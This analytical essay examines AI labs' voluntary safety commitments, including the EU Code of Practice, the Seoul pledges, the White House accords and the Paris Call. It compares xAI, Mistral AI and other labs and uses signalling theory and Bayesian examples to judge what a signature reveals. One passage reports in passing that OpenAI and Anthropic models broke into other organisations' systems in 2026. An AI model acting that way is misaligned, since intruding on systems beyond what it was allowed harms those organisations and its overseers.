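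If this explanation is right, xAI should resist disclosing its data in general but give way when a penalty is near, and it has done both. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the Californian law as modest on its face, yet xAI argued that it would expose trade secrets and force the company to speak. In Europe, xAI published its first summary on the official template 25 days before fines became possible. However, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Copyright chapter even though they have faced copyright lawsuits too, which counts against this explanation.

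Finally, xAI may have signed the safety chapter because it was the closest to what the company had already promised. xAI had pledged at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 to publish a safety framework, and its draft was five months old when it signed. If so, the signature should have changed little at first, and for eleven months it changed nothing visible in the framework. But the chapter requires far more than the draft did, including outside evaluators and reports to a regulator. Earlier promises also can't explain why xAI refused the other two chapters, since OpenAI and Anthropic had made safety promises before signing too, and they accepted all three.

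The last two explanations together are the most plausible. xAI signed the chapter on a subject it had already promised to address, but not the two that touch on its training data, which it has gone to court to keep private. Its stated preference for safety rules may be sincere as a view about regulation, but xAI was not quick to do what those rules require.

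## How the Code compares with summit pledges, and how well each has been kept

xAI and Mistral AI promised to publish a safety framework more than a year before the Code came out. They did so at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, alongside older companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Code asks for a similar document, but the two arrangements differ in who gets to read it and in what happens if a company never writes it.

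### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the pledges on 21 May 2024 with 16 companies, and four more joined later. The British government added them to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025.

There are eight commitments. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, quote the most important ones. A company promises to:

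- assess the risks of its most advanced models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless it can reduce the risk
- explain what it will do if a model reaches a threshold
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds

The rest concern governance inside the company and openness with the public. The companies also promised to publish a safety framework covering these points by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, about nine months after the first companies signed.

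Three of the 20 signatories are newer labs: xAI, Mistral AI and 01.AI, a Chinese developer founded in 2023. The other two Chinese signatories, MiniMax and Zhipu, are older. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI already existed but did not sign.

| | Seoul commitments | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| How specific it is | Eight general commitments and one deadline, for publishing the framework | Twelve commitments with detailed measures and many deadlines, some as short as two days |
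| Who sets the limits on risk | Each company | Each company |
| Who receives the information | Mainly the public, with sensitive details going to governments where appropriate | Mainly the AI Office; the public gets summaries only where necessary |
| Who checks | Nobody in particular; researchers count what companies publish | The AI Office |
| Penalty for failure | None, apart from damage to reputation | None under the Code itself, but fines for breaching the AI Act |
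| How a company leaves | No procedure; it can simply stop | It can withdraw at any time, but the Act still applies |

The Code is stricter than the summit pledges on almost every point except public disclosure. A company that sends the AI Office a complete Framework but publishes nothing may be complying with the Code while breaking its Seoul pledge. Outsiders can check whether a company has kept the Seoul pledge, at least in its simplest form, by looking for a framework on its website.

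### Whether companies kept the Seoul promises

According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had published no framework. The count appears to date from December 2025, when 12 companies had such policies, so some of the eight may have published one since.

The paper does not name the other five. Mistral AI is probably one of them, because it had published no framework by the deadline.

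| Newer lab | Framework promised in Seoul |
|---|---|
| xAI | A draft in February 2025 and a final version in August |
| Mistral AI | None by the deadline; probably still none in December 2025 |
| 01.AI | None by December 2025 |

If that is right, one of the three newer labs had published a framework, compared with 11 of the 17 older companies. Three labs are too few to support a general conclusion about young companies. Mistral AI's case is still awkward, because it has signed the whole Code and probably has to give the AI Office a Framework. It may have done so, but that would not fulfil its promise to the public.

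The pledge also achieved less than the twelve published frameworks suggest. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. When OpenAI reported on its voluntary commitments at the Paris summit, it cited its Preparedness Framework, which it had published after the earlier Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. For these two companies, the promise to publish required little new work. Publication has also become a weaker test of good faith since January 2026, when a California law began requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

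The hardest Seoul promise is not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot contain. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy, dropping its own commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that it cited collective action problems, meaning one company achieves little by stopping if its competitors carry on. METR's policy director worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no single step triggers a response.

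Whether this broke the Seoul promise is debatable, because Anthropic sets its own thresholds and could argue that it still has limits it would not cross. No one is responsible for deciding. Under the Code, by contrast, Anthropic may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under a Framework that the AI Office can read and challenge. That commitment still applies if Anthropic rewrites its own policy, though the company could try to change its acceptance criteria.

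Chinese labs have made separate promises at home. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results. A survey that Zhang and colleagues cite found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any results from risk evaluations. DeepSeek has therefore made safety commitments despite its absence from both the Seoul list and the Code, but outsiders have very little evidence for checking whether it has kept them.

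### The 2023 pledges to the White House

The most detailed study of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises covers pledges made to the White House rather than at a summit. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed eight commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, and none of them is a newer lab.

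The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping to the wording of the pledges as far as possible. They split the commitment on research into risks to society into four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company got a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence for a yes. They did not count press reports, leaks or analysis by outsiders.

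The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, took the top six places, and each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These figures measure public evidence that companies kept their pledges, but only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. A company might protect its model weights well and say nothing about it, because describing its defences could help an attacker. Some of the pledges also didn't fit their signatories well, because several of the companies mostly use models developed by others. Apple signed less than six months before the study ended.

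A high score is also limited as evidence that a pledge changed a company's conduct, because a company could get the same point for something it had done years earlier for its own reasons. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to make clear which actions a company would have taken anyway.

They recommend that pledges be precise, fit the kind of company that signs them, and allow the public to verify them. The Code does well on precision. It also fits its duties to the signatory to some extent, since its safety chapter is aimed at the few developers of the most capable models. It only partly meets the recommendation on verification, because the evidence goes to the AI Office and mostly isn't made public.

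### What outsiders know about adherence to the Code

People outside the AI Office therefore have to rely on what companies choose to publish about themselves, so they could not repeat the White House study for the Code's safety chapter with much confidence.

In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of how its practices align with the Code. Unlike a signature alone, the account gives readers specific claims to hold the company to. However, it is self-reported, and only the AI Office can compare it with the full Framework.

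Other signatories have public safety policies that allow a rougher comparison. Going by the descriptions in Zhang and colleagues, these policies overlap with the Code without matching it:

- Anthropic's policy has thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI that can do research and development on its own.
- OpenAI's has thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself.
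- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, undertakes to share information with the authorities when a model reaches a critical level of capability.

Harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must examine, appears in neither the first nor the second list of thresholds. Google DeepMind's commitment applies only if a model becomes dangerous, whereas the Code requires a report on every systemic-risk model that a signatory places on the EU market. These gaps don't show that the companies are breaking the Code. They wrote the policies to apply worldwide, in Anthropic's case two years before the Code existed, and may have given the AI Office a separate document that fills the gaps.

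There is also some evidence about conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic filed the incident reports the Code requires after their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, but the Commission found the reports incomplete. This evidence covers only one of ten commitments, and it exists only because of the break-ins.

Outsiders know even less about the three newer labs that signed all the chapters. Pleias and Black Forest Labs may have little to report because of the kinds of models they build. The best independent evidence about Mistral AI concerns documentation and comes from a study with a different purpose.

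### The MÖVE comparison

MÖVE is a benchmark that helps German public authorities choose language models. Researchers at Bundesdruckerei, the German government's printing and security company, tested 39 models from 13 providers on tasks such as summarising official documents, and graded how openly the providers describe their models. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) also compares signatories of the Code with the other providers.

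The transparency grade has 21 questions worth up to two points each, so the maximum is 42. The researchers based 20 of the questions on the Code's Model Documentation Form. They looked for answers on the provider's website, in model cards and in the developers' technical papers. Two people scored the answers independently. An AI model also scored them, and a team member reviewed the 27% of cases where its scores differed from the human ones.

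Signatories' models scored 27.6 on average, and the others scored 26.3. The researchers call the difference marginal and attribute it almost entirely to one domain, use and deployment, which includes acceptable-use policies and intended uses.

| Domain | Signatories | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Distribution and access | 76.8% | 84.9% |
| Architecture and properties | 93.5% | 100% |
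| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computing power and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

The signatories' lead in the first row probably has little to do with the Code. Most signatories in the sample sell access to their models, and companies that do so need usage policies for commercial and legal reasons. The other group contains more developers that release their models' weights, which also reveals the architecture. This helps to explain the second and third rows.

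The result is weaker still because the 21st question gives providers two points for having signed the Code, more than the 1.3-point gap between the groups. On the other 20 questions, which cover documentation, signatories averaged 25.6, slightly below non-signatories.

The signatories' results in Dalerci and colleagues' sample also come from only four companies, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2, came out in 2024, before there was a Code to follow. The Act gives developers of models that old until August 2027 to comply. Comparing only models released after the Code would be fairer, but it would leave very few to compare.

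Swiss AI, a newer lab that has not signed the Code, had the most transparent model. Its Apertus 70B scored 38 of the 40 points available to a non-signatory. Mistral AI, another newer lab, received two points for signing, but none of its models reached 31. Two of Meta's models reached 31 without those points.

MÖVE cannot show whether a lab's models are safe, and does not claim to. Its questions come from the Transparency chapter and cover matters such as licences, training data and energy use. None covers whether the lab tested the model for help with weapons, how well it protects the weights or what would make it cancel a release. A lab could describe a dangerous model in full and score 42. The benchmark doesn't quite measure adherence to the Transparency chapter either, because the chapter doesn't require labs to publish the documentation. A signatory could complete the form, send it to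 everyone entitled to it, and still get a low score from researchers who rely on public sources.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Governments and companies have kept making voluntary agreements since the Code came out. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the only newer lab among them.

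According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force. The Code's safety chapter also has rules on board oversight and audit. The accord may be stricter on auditing, since the Code lets signatories rely partly on internal auditors.

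Meta signed this accord after refusing to sign the Code, and xAI signed it after accepting only one of the Code's chapters. The accord is too recent for anyone to judge whether the companies are keeping it.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

Six weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron hosted a meeting at which governments and companies agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the Seoul commitments among the efforts that laid the groundwork for the agreement.

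Published versions of the declaration differ slightly in their signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI without explanation, which may be a mistake. The French and Dutch versions call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, while the Canadian version leaves out verification.

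Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs appear on both lists. Sakana AI, a Japanese lab founded in 2023, would be a third newer lab. xAI is on neither list. Google, Meta, the United States and China have not signed, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The declaration remained open to new signatories, so the lists may grow.

| Newer lab | Seoul, 2024 | The Code | White House accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
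|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | Safety and Security only | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | Yes | All three chapters | No | Yes |
| Black Forest Labs | No | All three chapters | No | Yes |
| Pleias | No | All three chapters | No | No |
| 01.AI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sakana AI | No | No | No | On the Canadian list only |

The text makes different demands of different parties. Everyone who signs agrees to work on a common framework for evaluating advanced models, to publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format, and to share information about serious incidents. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, make further promises of their own, and the strength of these varies:

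- They *commit* to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.
- They *commit* to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including models in training or in internal use.
- They support testing by independent evaluators, but only where this is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing practices.
- They *acknowledge* the danger that people will remove a model's safeguards, without promising a particular remedy.
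- They *recognise* the importance of internal testing, monitoring and protection for researchers who report problems.

The shutdown mechanism is the most concrete of these promises. The promise about independent evaluators is much weaker than the Code's requirement. Under the Code, a lab must use them before release unless the model is at least about as safe as a suitable reference model or the lab has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The phrase "existing practices" could also cover a lab that doesn't use independent evaluators at all.

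Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, one of the French groups behind the November open letter to EU leaders, says the declaration lacks enforcement power. She also notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* adds that the declaration has no sanctions, no binding deadlines and no international authority that could order a company to suspend a model. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also finds it unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

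The text of the Paris Call supports these objections. It sets no date by which a company must have a shutdown mechanism or publish its first findings, so in this respect it is vaguer than the Seoul commitments, which set a deadline. The signatories do also promise to comply with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, under those authorities' oversight. That promise could have real force in countries that have such standards, though the force would come from the national rules.

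The Code is open to the same complaint about shared limits, but the AI Act provides for sanctions. If Mistral AI failed to test a model with systemic risk, the Commission could fine it under the Act, whereas nobody could act under the Paris Call. The Commission could fine Sakana AI for the same failure only if the company placed such a model on the EU market.

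## Whether a signature under legal pressure reveals more than a voluntary pledge

A lab's signature might be evidence of its disposition, meaning how much it would do to keep its models safe if nobody could check or punish it, or of its conduct, meaning what it will do, whatever the reason. A lab that cares nothing for safety may still test its models thoroughly because it fears a fine, and one with only three safety staff may test them badly even if it cares a great deal.

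The threat of a fine gives a careless lab a reason to behave well, which makes its conduct easier to predict. It also makes good behaviour weaker evidence that a lab cares, because a careless lab would do the same.

Political scientists have debated a similar problem with treaties. States generally comply with the treaties they sign, but von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether they comply because they signed or because of the conditions that led them to sign. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), disputed her statistics and argued that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, added that because states choose which treaties to join, researchers must account for what members already wanted before inferring that a treaty has any effect.

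The same applies to the Code. If Mistral AI tests its next model well, the Code may have caused that, or the company may have signed because it already intended to test well. Someone judging the company's disposition needs to know which explanation is right, but someone who only wants to predict its conduct doesn't.

### What makes a signal informative

Economists usually approach the question of disposition with the model in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In Spence's example, one group of workers has a productivity of 1 and the other has a productivity of 2. Each unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 1/2.

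Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 on education to earn 1 more, so they don't get it. A more productive worker would spend only 0.75 to earn 1 more, so they do. Employers can then tell the two groups apart perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 units of education separates the two groups. Below 1, both groups get the education, and above 2, neither does, so the employer learns nothing. The employer also learns nothing if education is equally hard and expensive for both groups, because they then make the same choice. An act therefore distinguishes good types from bad ones only if it is harder or more expensive for the bad ones. If the Commission charged every signatory €1 million, the list of signatories would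 mainly show which labs could afford the fee.

For a signature to be evidence that a lab is careful, signing also has to be harder for careless labs than for careful ones. Spence notes that a signal may work for some kinds of job and not for others. Much of the Code requires labs to produce documents and meet deadlines, which is easier with a large legal department. A signature might therefore show how well staffed a lab is but little about how careful it is.

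Spence distinguishes signals from indices, which are visible characteristics that a person can't change. A lab's founding year is an index, and its home country is nearly one. All three newer labs that certainly signed in full are European, so an observer can't easily tell whether their signatures reflect their attitude to safety or their location.

His employers also learn how productive each worker is some time after hiring, and they correct their beliefs. Customers and researchers get much less of this feedback about the Code because most of the evidence goes to the AI Office, so they could misread signatures for years without noticing.

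CSET applied the idea to AI in a brief that distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. The Code and a summit pledge differ most in the third kind.

| Kind of cost | How it works | Summit pledge | Signing the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Breaking a public promise is embarrassing | Yes | Yes |
| Sunk costs | The lab pays at the start | Almost none | Small: a form and an executive's approval |
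| Installment costs | The lab pays later | Only if it chooses to keep the pledge | Reports, updates and outside evaluators for as long as it adheres |
| Reducible costs | The lab pays at the start but can recover the cost over time | Few | Some: it can reuse a Framework for later models |

### The case that the pressured signature reveals more

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Following the Code costs a lab more than keeping a summit pledge.
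2. The authorities can detect and punish a failure to do the work.
3. A lab that doesn't intend to do the work therefore has more to lose by signing the Code, and is more likely to stay away.

The first premise is the easiest to defend, because the Seoul commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as industry-led, require much less than the Code. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" to mean how easily someone can send a signal without performing the act that goes with it. A summit pledge is highly fakeable. Signing the Code is just as easy, but a signatory with a large model must soon give the AI Office documents, and it would be obvious if they were missing.

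The best evidence for the second premise comes from the chemical industry. After a series of accidents, including one that killed thousands in Bhopal, India, the American industry association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989. It had six codes with more than 100 management practices. Like the Code's safety chapter, it let companies set many of their own targets. Nobody outside the companies had to verify that they followed the programme, and the association had never expelled a member for not following it.

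King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members of the Responsible Care program with those of other chemical firms. Members started out dirtier than average for their sectors and improved no faster than non-members. In some calculations, they improved more slowly. King and Lenox call this kind of common standard a "smoke screen" because it makes firms look alike and so hides the poor performers.

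They contrast this with the American nuclear industry, whose own safety body was reportedly much more successful. A government regulator backed that body and could punish operators. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly says that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties to check compliance.

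The Code resembles the nuclear case more than the chemical one, since the AI Office is an outsider with access to confidential documents. It is less certain how well informed the office is in practice, because few of its staff work on AI safety. King and Lenox also warn that their study covers only one case and that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully.

The conclusion has the least direct evidence. The chemical study suggests that a code without sanctions attracts poor performers, but it doesn't show that sanctions would have kept them out. They might have joined anyway and improved, which would be good for the public but wouldn't make membership a better guide to a firm's disposition.

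### The case that it reveals less

The first objection is that the AI Act's duties bind a lab whether or not it signs. The Code's detailed testing and reporting look burdensome, but a lab with a systemic-risk model must do most of this work in some form anyway. A signature is therefore evidence that a lab is careful only to the extent that following the Code takes more work than proving compliance another way. It may even take less, because the Commission offers signatories an easier route. A careless lab looking for the least trouble would then sign too, and its signature would show only how it prefers to deal with the regulator.

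A second objection is that pressure makes sincere and insincere labs act alike. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, give this a formal basis. In their model, a person who does a good deed to the extent *a* gets a direct benefit of

(v_a + v_y × y) × a − C(a)

Here v_a is how much the person cares about the good cause, v_y is how much they care about money, y is the reward for each unit of the deed, and C(a) is its cost. The person also gains or loses reputation, depending on what others infer from the deed.

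Observers can see a person's contribution and the reward for it, but not how much the person values contributing (v_a) or the reward (v_y). A large contribution made without a reward is good evidence of a high v_a, but one made for a large reward could just as well come from someone with a high v_y. Avoiding a fine works like a reward, so outsiders can't tell a lab that signs the Code to avoid trouble from one that signs out of conviction.

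The third objection is that a signatory can withdraw at any time without a penalty under the Code. A lab could sign, gain good publicity and leave when the work became a burden. In its FAQ, the European Commission promises "increased trust from the Commission and other stakeholders" to signatories that adhere to the Code, but a lab might gain some of that trust before anyone checked whether it was complying.

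There is also evidence that pressure makes commitments less reliable. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had committed to regulating themselves followed through more often when they had done so without an explicit threat of sanctions, which favours the voluntary pledge. But they also followed through more often when they and their competitors were under heavy surveillance, and a summit pledge involves no surveillance.

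Voluntary promises can also change what companies do. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford wrote from the Paris summit in February 2025 that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had just published safety frameworks. The summit was the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. No law required the frameworks at the time, so the pledge probably affected at least their timing.

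### How each side can answer

The objection about binding duties mostly stands for labs that must meet the safety requirements. Defenders of the pressured signature can reply that choosing to sign, rather than comply another way, is informative. The Code specifies what a signatory must do, including deadlines in days, whereas a lab using its own methods can keep its promises vague and hope the AI Office never examines them closely. A lab planning to do the minimum might therefore prefer not to sign. This reply would be convincing if the AI Office were stricter with signatories than with other labs, but the Commission has promised roughly the opposite.

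The argument is weaker for labs with only small models, such as Pleias, because the law didn't push such labs towards the safety chapter. But signing that chapter may not have required anything of Pleias.

The defenders have a better answer on motives. Bénabou and Tirole find that publicity can also make the motive for a good deed harder to judge, since observers begin to suspect that people do it for appearances. A summit pledge has this problem because a company makes it in front of heads of government and the press. Even without legal pressure, a pledge can bring outside rewards, and some companies may have made one hoping to prevent legislation.

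A lab that withdrew from the Code would disappear from the public list of signatories but keep its legal duties, and the AI Office would probably ask why it left. The critics can reply that this supports their view, because a lab that gains little by leaving also gave up little by joining. Still, a company can abandon a summit pledge and remain on the list of those who made it.

The critics have to account for the evidence from the chemical industry. They can point out that the trade association required its members to join Responsible Care, so firms didn't join as freely as AI companies made their summit pledges. They can also accept that sanctions improve conduct but deny that the improvement reveals anything about a firm's disposition.

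### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much difference this could make. It is a formula for updating an estimate after seeing new evidence. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an observer thinks that 40% of labs are committed to safety, in the sense that they would do most of the work without being forced. Out of 1,000 labs, 400 are committed and 600 are not. If 90% of the committed labs and 80% of the others make a summit pledge, 360 committed and 480 uncommitted labs do so. The share of committed labs among those that pledge is

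360 ÷ (360 + 480) ≈ 43%

Among the 160 labs that decline, 40 are committed, or 25%. The table compares this with two assumptions about the Code.

| | Committed labs that sign | Uncommitted labs that sign | Chance that a signatory is committed | Chance that a refuser is committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit pledge | 90% | 80% | 43% | 25% |
| Code, if some uncommitted labs stay away | 95% | 75% | 46% | 12% |
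| Code, if nearly every lab signs | 95% | 94% | 40% | 36% |

The second row represents the first side's view. The signature on the Code is better evidence than the pledge, but only by three percentage points, and neither changes the observer's original estimate of 40% by much. In the third row, legal pressure has led almost all the uncommitted labs to sign, so the signature provides almost no evidence.

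The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what share of uncommitted labs sign the Code. If 75% do, the Code is a slightly better signal than the pledge. If 95% of committed labs sign the Code, the two signals are equally good when about 84% of uncommitted labs sign it, and the pledge is better if more do.

### When refusal reveals more than assent

In the second row, a signature raises the estimate by 6 points and a refusal lowers it by 28. This is partly arithmetic, because the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the original 40%. If 83% of labs sign, a signature can raise the estimate only a little, and a refusal must lower it by much more.

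The result depends on three assumptions: most labs sign, committed labs rarely refuse, and every lab without a signature faced the choice and declined.

The second assumption may be wrong. A careful lab might refuse to sign because it takes commitments seriously and doubts that it could keep all of the Code's. *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design* (Böhmelt and Butkutė, 2017) makes a related argument about environmental agreements: democratic leaders may find a strict, legally binding treaty less attractive because they expect to lose political support at home if they fail to comply. If only 80% of committed labs sign the Code, while 75% of uncommitted labs still do, the chance that a refuser is committed rises from 12% to 35%, so a refusal is only weak evidence that a lab is uncommitted.

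The other two assumptions fit the established companies much better than the newer labs. Most of the large American developers signed, and Meta publicly refused. Among well-known labs founded since 2023, at least as many are absent from the list as signed, and some of the absent labs have nothing on the European market or no model that the safety chapter covers. If 40% of committed newer labs signed and 20% of the others did, a signature would raise the estimated probability that a lab is committed from 40% to 57%, while absence would lower it only to 33%. The lesson is then reversed, because a signature is more informative than absence.

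Bénabou and Tirole similarly conclude that people follow social norms mainly to avoid shame when few people lack goodwill and good excuses for not taking part are rare. When excuses are common, people who take part gain honour, and those who abstain lose less standing. Safe Superintelligence has a good excuse for not signing, because it sells nothing. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have a weaker excuse, but neither has announced a refusal, and treating their silence as a refusal would give it too much weight.

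### From disposition to conduct

A signature can be weak evidence of a lab's disposition and still go with better conduct. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that committed labs test their next large model carefully before release 95% of the time under an enforced law and 80% without one, because some lack the staff. Uncommitted labs do so 70% of the time under the law and 20% without it.

| | Chance that the lab is committed | Does an enforced law apply? | Chance of careful testing |
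|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the Code | 46% | Yes | 81% |
| Refused the Code | 12% | Yes | 73% |
| Made only a summit pledge | 43% | No | 46% |

The signatory of the Code and the company with only a summit pledge are almost equally likely to be committed, but their expected conduct is very different, mostly because of the law. The lab that refused to sign the Code is also likely to test carefully, because the AI Act applies to it too. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the whole difference in conduct between signatories and companies with only summit pledges to the signature.

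The signature is more informative if enforcement is weak. Suppose the law raises careful testing among uncommitted labs only to 30%. Careful testing then falls to 60% for the signatory and 38% for the refuser, so the gap grows from 8 points to 22. A lab's own commitment makes the most difference when nobody forces it to test carefully, which is also when an observer would most like the signature to be informative.

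Signing could also affect conduct directly. It gives a lab's safety staff a document to cite when managers want to skip a test, and it shows the AI Office which measures to check. No one has yet measured either effect for the Code.

### What the choice of chapters adds

A lab that can sign individual chapters reveals more about its preferences than one that must sign the whole Code or none of it. Suppose two labs compare the benefit of signing each chapter with the benefit of complying in their own way. The numbers, again invented, are positive when the lab is better off signing.

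| | Safety and Security | Transparency | Copyright | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | +3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Lab B | +3 | −1 | −4 | −2 |

If labs had to sign the whole Code or none of it, Lab A would sign and Lab B would refuse. An observer might conclude that only A cared about safety, although both value the safety chapter equally. When labs can sign chapters separately, both sign only the safety chapter, and the observer sees that they both value it.

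xAI's partial signature shows that it preferred to follow the Code on safety but take its own approach to transparency and copyright. An all-or-nothing Code would have hidden this preference, and xAI might have looked like Meta, which didn't sign.

Signing only the safety chapter shows that a lab prefers it to the other two, but not how strongly. The lab could think the safety work is important, or it could simply object to that chapter least, perhaps because it reveals less to the public. Leaving out a chapter also doesn't show that a lab objects to the underlying duty, because the lab still has to comply by other means.

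The option to sign a single chapter also affects what can be inferred from the other companies' decisions. Meta could have accepted the safety chapter alone, and after 31 July 2025 it had xAI's example. Its continued absence therefore suggests that it prefers its own methods in all three areas, an inference that refusing an all-or-nothing Code would not have supported. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs accepted the Copyright chapter when they could have left it out. They may have wanted its easier route to compliance, or a place on the list of full signatories.

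### Timing

The first companies signed about a year before the Commission could fine anyone. This arguably makes their signatures more informative, because they had more freedom to wait and because Short and Toffel's result suggests that organisations keep their commitments more often when they make them without an explicit threat. The comparison isn't exact, because the AI Act already set out the fines and the date they would begin.

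On another view, signing early committed a lab to little. A lab could get publicity from appearing on the first list, and for a year the AI Office could not formally demand a document from it. The lab could also have planned to leave the Code before August 2026.

The 2023 White House commitments give slight support to the first view. Wang and colleagues found that companies that signed earlier tended to score higher for keeping their promises. But the government approached the leading developers first, and those companies also had the most staff and the most practice at publishing safety documents, so signing early may have had nothing to do with their scores.

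Staying on the list once the fines began probably reveals more than joining it early. Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs, Pleias and xAI were still on it in September 2026. By then each had had a full year to learn what the Code required and could have left without a penalty. Inertia may explain some of this, since staying requires no decision, and a well-known lab would have attracted attention by leaving then.

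A lab that signs now does so under more pressure. If one of the companies that received a formal request in August 2026 joined the Code soon afterwards, the request would be the obvious explanation. The signature could still mark a real change in the lab's conduct, but it would be poor evidence of what the lab wanted to do before the request.

### Pressure from Washington

American labs have also faced pressure in the other direction. When the Commission published the first signatories on 1 August 2025, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, Bertuzzi reported at the time. If that were true, those companies' signatures would reveal almost nothing about them. Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could decline, although refusing may have been harder for companies that depend more on European goodwill.

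The criticism may have made signing riskier for an American lab than for a European one. A company that needs government contracts, export permissions or political support at home has a reason to avoid a document its government dislikes. By Spence's condition, an American signature is stronger evidence of commitment than a European one only if the criticism deters uncommitted labs more than committed ones.

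In the second row of the earlier table, 95% of committed and 75% of uncommitted labs sign. If pressure from Washington kept a fifth of the would-be signatories in each group from signing, those shares would fall to 76% and 60%. The chance that a signatory is committed would remain 46%, but the chance that a refuser is committed would rise from 12% to 29%, because more committed labs would be among the refusers. If the pressure instead deterred only uncommitted labs, so that 95% of committed and 60% of uncommitted labs signed, the chance would rise from 46% to 51% for a signatory and fall from 12% to 8% for a refuser.

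Observers should therefore be slower to think badly of an American lab that didn't sign, such as Thinking Machines Lab, only if pressure from Washington also kept committed labs from signing. It could have, since a committed lab may need the administration's goodwill as much as any other. But there is no public evidence that the administration's criticism changed any company's decision. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed despite it, and xAI signed one chapter.

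### Evidence that would settle the question

Published work on what AI companies' promises signal is mostly conceptual, and none of it measures whether signing the Code predicts what a lab does. The AI Office is best placed to find out, and it could compare how well signatories and non-signatories meet the same duties and publish the results without naming companies.

If both groups did equally well, that would support the view that a signature reveals only a preferred route to compliance. If signatories did better, researchers would next need to compare labs similar in size, home country and earlier record, for the reason Lupu gives. If the difference then disappeared, observers would have learned little from the signature that they couldn't already see. If it remained, the signature would have given them new information, but the comparison still wouldn't show whether the Code had attracted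 better labs or improved them.

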